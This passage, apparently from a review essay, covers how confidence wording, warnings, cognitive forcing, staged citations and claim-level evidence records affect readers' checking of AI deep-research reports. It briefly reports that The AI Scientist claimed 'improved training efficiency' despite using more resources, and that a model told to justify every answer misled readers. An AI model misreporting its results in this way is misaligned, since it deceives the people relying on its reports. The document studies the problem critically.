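In their experiments on explanation length, Steyvers and colleagues also tested marking uncertainty in words. They had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, regardless of the models' real confidence. People's estimates of how likely the answer was to be right closely followed the wording.

The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matched its internal confidence. They used two cut-off points to divide the model's internal confidence into low, medium and high, and kept only the ratings where the wording fitted: "not sure" for low, "somewhat sure" for medium and "sure" for high.

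In the remaining ratings, people's confidence was much closer to the models' accuracy than with ordinary explanations. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with strong statistical evidence of improvement for two of the three models and moderate evidence for the third. Both gaps between human and model confidence narrowed, though people's calibration was still generally worse than the models'.

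No participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. Someone who did might learn to rely on the phrases, or stop noticing them. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. The councillor would be in a better position, because a warning about the Eastmere figure could lead them to call the transport office.

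These results don't necessarily conflict with Li and Aral's, because Li and Aral measured average trust, whereas Steyvers and colleagues measured how much more people trusted right answers than wrong ones. Suppose readers see ten right answers and ten wrong ones, and rate their trust in each at 80 out of 100. One set of marks lowers every rating to 60. Another leaves the right answers at 80 and lowers the wrong ones to 40. Average trust falls to 60 in both cases, but only the second set helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

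The wording also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...".

### Finer marks did not produce better answers

A deep research report contains many claims, so a single score for the whole document would give readers little information about any one of them. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed marks help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no marks, while the others saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. Everyone could open links or search the web.

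| Marks | Change compared with no marks |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each reasoning step | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking of outside sources |
| Shading on individual words | More agreement with the AI |

None of the marks reliably improved accuracy. The researchers suggest the questions may have been too hard for the participants. They also deliberately kept poor marks in the experiment, because current models often sound sure when they are wrong. Readers can't benefit from a mark that misses the error.

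The drop in outside checking is worrying for research reports. A diagram that breaks an answer into supporting and opposing points, each with a percentage, may look as if somebody has already examined the argument. The increase in agreement with word shading is harder to explain. Perhaps readers took the unshaded words as confirmed, but the experiment didn't test this. The three kinds of mark also came from different scoring methods and looked different on the screen, so the level of detail may not explain the results.

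In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people solve logic problems or estimate quantities in pictures, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The advice carried a disclaimer, had its uncertain words highlighted, or gave an argument that implied the answer without stating it. These designs reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people grew more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

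### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

In their June 2026 review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin separate three steps that researchers often treat as one: skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification and reliance. A disclaimer is meant to prompt skepticism, but most studies measure only reliance. If reliance doesn't change, the reader may have ignored the warning, believed it but not checked the answer, or checked and missed the error.

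General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues in the review. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not detectably change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

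Readers of a long report have particular reason to find such a warning useless, because it applies equally to all 142 claims, like marking every claim 80%. Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. For a deep research agent, the equivalent might be a note that its links usually work but its conclusions are often stronger than the cited studies support.

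Cues that make checking easier may also work better than general warnings. According to the review, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Li and Aral, who measured trust rather than reliance, found a less favourable result for citations.

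### Making readers think first

Some designs try to slow the reader down through cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick judgement so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or must consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. An AI system can make people wait for its answer or commit to their own answer before seeing it.

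In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that force people to think about an AI's suggestions, comparing them with two kinds of AI explanation and with no AI, on decisions about nutrition. They expected the designs to reduce reliance on wrong suggestions but also to make people like the system less. According to Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, this cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but users gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. A company that chooses features by user satisfaction would therefore tend to drop those designs.

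Committing to an answer first isn't enough by itself. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues did this, and the added designs still didn't generally help them tell good advice from bad.

Forcing also takes time, and more of it for longer texts. A 30-second pause for each of 142 claims would add 71 minutes to the reading. A single pause before the reader opens the report would be more practical. The councillor could write down a guess at the cost of free buses and then look into any large difference from the agent's figure. But the guess would be little help if the councillor had no idea what a town spends on buses.

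Another option is to show the evidence before the conclusion. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for food scientists that does this. The team chose this design partly because cognitive forcing encourages people to reflect but doesn't show them where the error is. The six researchers who tried the system inspected the evidence before revealing the answer and traced some discrepancies to the system's searches. They couldn't detect missing information if the searches hadn't found it and they didn't already know it. With so few users and no comparison group, the study can't show whether they caught more errors than they would have otherwise.

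### What changes in a full report

Long reports make false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose software marks three quarters of the 18 unsupported claims in a 142-claim report, but also a third of the 124 sound ones. The councillor would see about 55 marks, about 41 of them on sound claims, and might soon start ignoring them. The 87 unmarked claims would still include four or five unsupported ones, which the councillor might assume had been verified. Setting a higher threshold for marking claims would reduce the false alarms but leave more errors unmarked.

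Marking individual words or sentences also works poorly for some errors. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything they doubted in long AI answers. Participants picked out words, sentences and passages, but also relationships between statements. One wondered how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. Similarly, a report's conclusion may be too strong even if each sentence leading up to it is sound.

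Cautious wording doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports a claim. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study of exaggerated conclusions, one report on how an AI system can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks included the claim that this protection should be "soft and probabilistic" and that an important setting "may eventually be revised". Despite the "may", the judge scored the claim 4 out of 5 for exaggeration, because it ruled out stricter methods that the cited research had found effective.

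Without the full documents, telling an agent to match each claim to the evidence isn't enough either. Doing so cut the share of misleading conclusions from 29% to 26% for Luna and from 61% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 5.

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deep research agent that updates a confidence score as it works and attaches scores to the claims in its report. A trained component sets the score by judging how well the evidence gathered so far supports the current conclusion. On a benchmark of search questions, its normalised calibration error was 0.34, slightly better than the best of six other models (0.36 to 0.53) but still far from the ideal of zero.

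The agent's published working notes show how such a score can mislead. While researching the investor Duan Yongping, the agent found a search extract listing three investment principles, and its confidence score was 3. It then opened the page, and the score rose to 8. But the text it received was identical to the extract, so the score rose without new evidence.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the agent scores claims backed by numbers or scientific facts higher than speculative topics. This is sensible up to a point, but some agents attach invented statistics to real sources, and a high score would make those statistics more convincing. Yuan and colleagues say their method significantly increases users' trust, but their evidence is benchmark results and case studies.

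*DualStake* (2026) asks a deep research agent for its confidence after every search and again after its answer. The scores after the last search and after the answer rest on the same evidence, so new information can't explain a difference between them. The agent performed about as well with these questions as without them, which suggests that collecting such scores doesn't substantially hurt performance. This result doesn't show whether readers can use the scores.

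The closest test with readers is the main experiment by Mei and colleagues, in which 18 people had limited time and effort to check long AI answers before handing them on. They used one version of a tool that showed ordinary confidence marks and another that showed a ranked list of passages to inspect, with reasons for doubting each one and suggestions for what to do next. The ranked list helped them check more efficiently, direct their effort better and feel less overloaded. This suggests that readers of long texts need help deciding which marks to act on first. The experiment doesn't show that marks are better than none, because both versions marked uncertainty.

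## Can a report be built so that its weak claims are easy to find?

In one experiment, people who saw the relevant passages beside an AI answer judged it faster than people who had to search the whole source, with no clear loss of accuracy. People who saw an AI's argument for the answer instead of the passages were even faster, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the whole source. Researchers have proposed several ways to build evidence into cited reports, but their tests with readers used short answers or single claims, so we don't know how readers would use these designs in a full deep research report.

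### What users asked for

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, watched 21 people use answer engines, AI search tools that write a short cited answer. All of them had a PhD or were working towards one. Each tried YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity alongside Google, first with questions from their own field and then with debate questions, such as why zoos should exist. They spoke their thoughts aloud, and the researchers sorted their complaints into 16 types and drew up 16 design recommendations. These complaints have the most to do with finding weak claims:

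| Complaint | Participants who raised it | Matching recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source doesn't support the statement | 21 of 21 | Double-check for misattributions |
| The answer gives only one side | 19 of 21 | Provide balanced answers |
| Claims have no citation | 18 of 21 | Avoid unsupported citations |
| The wording is too confident | 16 of 21 | Provide objective detail |
| Checking the answer is extra work | 14 of 21 | Localize citations |
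| The citation format is unfamiliar | 12 of 21 | Make citations interactive |

One participant complained that an engine could easily list its sources without showing which part of each it had used. The same person liked Copilot's citations, which showed the source when the user hovered over a sentence.

Venkit and colleagues turned their recommendations into eight measures, including the citation accuracy and source necessity scores in the August 2025 audit. But seven of the 16 recommendations have no measure, including making citations interactive and giving no answer when the search finds nothing. So a developer could do well in such an audit without making a report easier to check.

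Participants also opened more sources when a debate question went against their own view (an average of 1.7) than when it matched (0.5). If a display lets readers choose what to inspect, they may look hardest at the claims they dislike, which aren't necessarily the weakest.

### Opening a citation in stages

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, designed a display that reveals the evidence behind a citation a little at a time:

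1. The reader clicks a cited sentence, and the software splits it into separate claims.
2. The reader picks a claim. Coloured bars show how many passages support or contradict it, drawing on every source the answer cites.
3. Clicking a bar brings up the passages.
4. A button opens the source at the right place, next to a short AI-written explanation of how the passage relates to the claim.
5. If the passage relies on another paper, the reader can expand that citation and see passages from the other paper.

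The last step would help with a common problem in reports, where several sources seem to agree because they all repeat the same one.

Fifteen graduate and medical students tried the display. Each spent ten minutes using it to review the evidence for one claim, and ten minutes reviewing another claim with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about a set of papers. Both tools had the same sources. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence, and a PhD student who didn't know which tool they had used graded the results. The average grade was 4.0 with the display and 2.9 with the chatbot. The claims rewritten after using the display were more specific and more accurate, but they didn't contain significantly more evidence.

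The students also remembered more of what they had read after using the display. They correctly answered 51% of questions about whether particular evidence had appeared in the sources, compared with 17% after using the chatbot. Much of the gap came from students saying they couldn't recall, which counted as wrong. The test also favoured the display, because the researchers had picked the evidence from the display's list of passages.

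These results show that the display helped readers understand a claim already pointed out to them, but not that it would help anyone find a weak claim in a long report. The study included a multiple-choice question on how well the evidence justified the claim, which would have tested the students' judgement more directly, but the paper gives no result for it. Although the display marked contradicting evidence in red, only seven of the 15 students filtered the list to see it.

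The software's labels were imperfect too. An outside judge agreed with all its "contradicting" labels but only 73.5% of its "supporting" ones. Most of the passages whose "supporting" label the judge rejected were on topic but lacked specific evidence, which is also the usual fault in deep research citations. Only 36% of the passages labelled as original supporting evidence contained original data or results, and another 40% contained arguments or interpretation.

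The prototype is too slow for a commercial search tool, and the researchers had to look up some of the papers by hand. It also uses only sources that the answer already cites. If the councillor's report cited six towns where free buses worked and none where they failed, the bars would show only support.

### Fixing the facts before writing the sentences

Another approach is to change how the agent writes. Most agents gather material, draft the prose and attach citations as they go. CLAIMWRITER, from Wu's 2026 paper on faithful reports, first extracts facts from the sources and assigns them to sections of an outline. It then drafts each section from claims still linked to their sources. This method cut hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5.

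In a report with 18 invented claims, a reduction of that size would leave between four and seven. The remaining errors would be harder to find by spot checks. If four remained, a reader who checked 10 of the report's 142 claims at random would have about a 74% chance of missing them all. But each check should be quicker, because the link leads to a particular fact and not just to a web page.

*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) tests a stricter method, called claim-locked reporting, for writing about statistical results. Before drafting, the system works out the direction of each finding, such as whether a treatment raised or lowered blood pressure, and records it in a ledger. The text then has to follow the ledger. In a human audit of 120 reports on randomised trials, none reversed the direction of a finding, although four left it unclear. The other methods reversed between 5.6% and 14.3% of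 the findings whose direction the auditors could determine.

The audit found no reversals in 116 clear cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.6%. It assumed the direction in the ledger was correct and checked only whether the writing preserved it, so a mistake made while reading the source would pass into the report unchanged.

Four reviewers also counted faults in extracts from reports on brain scans, without knowing which method had produced each one. These are their average counts:

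| Writing method | Overly strong wording | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| Hybrid | 1.85 | 2.33 |
| Claim-locked | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The hybrid method toned down the wording but produced more unsupported content than free writing, so a partial restriction may not be enough. It is also unclear how well the strict version would work outside statistics. Software can record the direction of a trial result, but a judgement about whether a town should abolish bus fares combines many findings of different kinds.

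These methods mainly reduce the number of weak claims. They help readers find the remaining ones only if the finished report lets them see the links.

### A record for every claim

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should record the evidence for each key claim while it works, including conflicting evidence. Many systems already log their searches and the pages they open. Such a log might show that an agent opened Eastmere's press release at step 14, but not which sentence in the report depends on it or whether the press release supports that sentence.

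The problem starts with the search, where agents often find sources by measuring how similar a page's text is to the query. A page showing that free buses reduced car traffic and a page showing that they didn't will both score highly because they use the same words. Unless the agent records how each page bears on the claim, that information can be lost before the report is written. Hirsch and colleagues found that facts and citations get lost or altered as agents pass notes to one another.

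One example from Rasheed and colleagues is The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments and writes papers about them. It tried to reduce the resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but used more resources, yet its paper still claimed "improved training efficiency". A record linking the original aim to the results would have exposed the mismatch. A second AI agent reviewing the draft could easily miss it, because such reviewers often see the same material as the writer and check only whether the paper is consistent with itself.

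Rasheed and colleagues propose judging agents on four things: how many claims have recorded evidence, whether that evidence is sound, whether the report reveals contradictions, and how much effort an audit takes. Audit effort is the closest to what readers need, and most citation audits don't measure it. Rasheed and colleagues argue for this standard but don't test whether it helps readers.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes what such a record could contain. Its writing system, AutoPaper, stores several facts about each draft sentence:

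- where the evidence came from
- whether the citation is correct
- whether the evidence supports the sentence
- how cautious the wording is
- what revision the sentence needs next.

If people have checked the sentence, the record also includes each checker's verdict and whether the checkers agreed. This would be more informative than a single confidence mark, because a reader could see whether a low rating came from a missing source, a bad citation or overly strong wording.

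### Putting the doubtful claims first

Few readers will open a record for every claim, so software also has to suggest where to begin. *EVIDENCELENS* (Gu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for financial analysts that arranges an AI answer as a grid. Each row is a claim, and each column is a piece of evidence from the text, tables or charts of a company report. A cell is green if the evidence supports the claim and red if it contradicts it. A nearly empty row means the claim has little evidence, and a row with both colours means the evidence conflicts.

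The prototype ranks claims for review with this formula:

priority = 0.5 × (confidence − support) + 0.3 × conflict + 0.1 × one type + 0.1 × weak explanation

Confidence and support range from 0 to 1, and the first term is zero if support is higher than confidence. The other terms are either 0 or 1. They add points if any evidence contradicts the claim, if all the evidence is of one type (such as text), and if the claim explains why something happened but has support below 0.65.

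Here is how the formula would rank some claims from the councillor's report, using invented scores and assuming that all the evidence is text:

| Claim | Confidence | Support | Conflict found? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys rose because the buses were free | 0.9 | 0.3 | No | 0.50 |
| Journeys rose by 12% | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.45 |
| Journeys rose by 12% | 0.9 | 0.8 | No | 0.15 |

The explanation ranks first because the agent assigns it high confidence on little evidence. The 12% figure ranks just below it if the software has found a conflicting source, but much lower if it hasn't. The ranking is therefore reliable only if the software searches well for evidence against each claim.

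Gu and colleagues illustrate the prototype with two scenarios. In one, an AI answer states that one-off items were not a major reason for a company's higher profit margin, and the grid shows evidence against this in a footnote, a table and a chart. They outline a user study but don't report one, so nobody knows whether analysts would catch more errors with the grid than with ordinary citations.

Disagreement between AI checkers may also help identify weak claims. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims from AI answers about heart conditions, all of which one AI checker had accepted. Of the claims that a second AI checker disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims picked at random. These rates imply three errors among 11 disputed claims and two among the other 89, so the exact ratio between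 the two rates is uncertain.

The errors were also small enough for a reader to overlook. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, and another upgraded a recommendation to the strongest class. A second checker could point a reader to details like these even if it were too unreliable to decide whether they are correct.

When a report flags a claim that its sources don't support, "no evidence found" is a more accurate label than "probably wrong." In tests of financial agents for *AgenticFinBench*, many claims had no support in the material the agent had collected but turned out to be true. If the auditors had treated every unsupported claim as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of their accusations would have been false alarms.

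### What happens when people see the evidence

All these designs are based on the assumption that people judge claims better when they can see the evidence. Irons and colleagues tested this in their study of trust and reliance, in which 162 members of the public each judged 15 answers about three news articles on endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

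One group of 54 people could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns of the table don't appear in the paper, but can be calculated from its average scores and the 30% error rate.

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
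|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the groups made very different kinds of error. People with the AI explanation accepted almost everything, including most of the wrong answers. People with the three paragraphs accepted the fewest wrong answers but rejected the most right ones, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

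Which kind of error is worse depends on how much damage each causes. Take the councillor's payoffs from earlier, 10 for using a right claim and −40 for using a wrong one, in a report where 87.5% of claims are right. If the councillor made errors at the same rates as these participants, the average payoff per claim, ignoring the effort of checking, would be about 6.6 with the full article, 6.4 with the paragraphs and 5.6 with the explanation, compared with 3.75 for accepting every claim. The paragraphs are nearly as good as the full article and take less time, and even the misleading explanation would be better than not checking.

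The explanation group got unusually bad advice. Participants were told that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. The model still sometimes objected to a wrong answer. A model asked to look for faults would probably have misled people less. This group also couldn't open the article, whereas a reader of a cited report can usually follow the link.

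Still, the result fits earlier evidence. Irons and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI explanations made fact-checking faster but also made people more likely to accept false claims when the explanation supported those claims. Showing a case for and a case against each claim seems to reduce but not eliminate this problem. The 2023 models are long out of date, but newer models won't necessarily solve the problem, because better writing could make a wrong explanation more convincing.

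People in the explanation group trusted the AI that had supplied the answers more than the other groups did, at 5.4 on a 7-point scale compared with 4.1 and 4.3. But they didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the paragraphs or the article. An explanation can apparently raise trust in an answer even if the reader doesn't especially trust the explanation.

What people saw had little effect on their accuracy for simple facts, such as a study's location. For lists and summaries, such as a study's main finding, people with the full article did significantly better than people with the AI explanation. They also seemed to do better than people with the three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. Many important claims in a deep research report are summaries, which makes them the hardest to check from a few extracts.

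This is a problem for the staged citations of Kambhamettu and colleagues, which put an AI explanation next to each passage. The explanation may do less harm there than it did in this experiment, because readers can also look at the passage and the full source. But the students' study didn't test what happens when the explanation is wrong.

### One claim with all its evidence

A display for the claim about Eastmere could combine the best parts of these designs. The town and its documents are again invented.

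| Part of the display | What the councillor would see |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Bus journeys in Eastmere rose by 12% in the year after the town abolished fares. |
| Quoted passage | "Passengers made 12% more journeys in our first fare-free year." (Press release, Eastmere transport office) |
| Relation | Supports the claim. The figure comes from the office's own counting machines. |
| Conflicting source | "The new machines counted many passengers twice. A hand count suggests a rise of 4%." (Minutes, Eastmere audit committee) |
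| Not found | Any count by an outside body. Searches: "Eastmere bus survey", "Eastmere passenger numbers". |

With the quoted passage, the councillor doesn't have to search the press release and could see if the citation pointed to the wrong page. The relation is more informative than "supports" because it states where the number came from, which an AI can report without arguing that the number is right.

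The rules that *CompareDR* gives its AI judge would help the software record how each source relates to a claim. A source that supports only part of a claim counts as partial support. A page that fails to open doesn't count as a contradiction, and neither does a result obtained under different conditions. A 4% rise in a neighbouring town would therefore be useful context, but it wouldn't belong in the row for conflicting sources.

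If the agent never finds the minutes, that row will be empty and the false claim will look sound. The last row would then be the only warning, because it shows that no outside body has confirmed the figure. That row has to include the agent's searches so the councillor can tell whether the agent looked for a second count and found none, or never looked.

If the agent does find the minutes, it should revise the sentence, for example to say that the transport office announced a 12% rise but a hand count suggests 4%. The conflict row is most useful when the agent can't tell which source is right, or when it has chosen one and the reader may disagree.

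An agent could fill in such a display while writing, or a separate checker could do it afterwards. Huang and colleagues' checker searches for its own evidence, so it might find the minutes even if the original agent missed them.

### The cost to readers, and who might build it

The display for this one claim contains about 90 words. Displays for all 142 claims in a typical OpenAI report would come to almost 13,000 words, about twice the average length of the reports. They would have to stay hidden until the reader opened them, so the report would also need a ranking or some other cue to show which ones to open.

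Reading time is a bigger problem. Checking 142 claims would take 78 minutes at 33 seconds each, the time people took per answer with three paragraphs. That is much less than the six hours in the earlier estimate, but the answers in that experiment were simple and came from short news articles. Checking a whole report would take almost 24 hours at ten minutes per claim, the time the students had for their reviews. The councillor would have time to check perhaps three or four claims that closely.

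Organisations that suffer when a claim is wrong have the clearest reason to want such a display. Irons and colleagues note that policies in law, research and healthcare often make AI users responsible for the accuracy of the output. A law firm that could be penalised for citing an invented case would probably pay for software that makes such cases easy to spot. Public funders may also be interested, since the US defence research agency DARPA helped pay for the work on staged citations.

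Companies that sell general-purpose agents have weaker incentives. Voters on Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, and participants in Li and Aral's experiment trusted answers less when colours marked the doubtful parts. A company that revealed the conflicts in its own reports could look less reliable than a rival that hid them, and it would have to pay for the extra processing. But good evidence displays can be well received. Students who tried the staged citations rated the main features above 6 out of 7 for usefulness on average, although they were used to reading research papers and the general public may be less enthusiastic.

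Some products already offer parts of the display. Elicit, a research tool that extracts data from papers, shows passages that closely match its answers. ScholarQA shows an excerpt when the reader clicks a citation. Scite, a search tool for academic papers, sorts citations by whether they support or contrast with a finding. Perplexity and Google link to the full source, so the reader has to find the passage. ChatGPT adds a history of the agent's activity, which might help a patient reader work out what it searched for but doesn't list what it failed to find for each claim.

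Users can also ask an agent to quote its evidence and list any conflicts, though the agent may not have read enough to do this well. Singha Roy and colleagues found that such instructions work much better when the agent has the full documents. A councillor who asks for a list of conflicts should therefore also ask the agent to read the full text of every source it cites, and should then check a few of the quotations against the originals.
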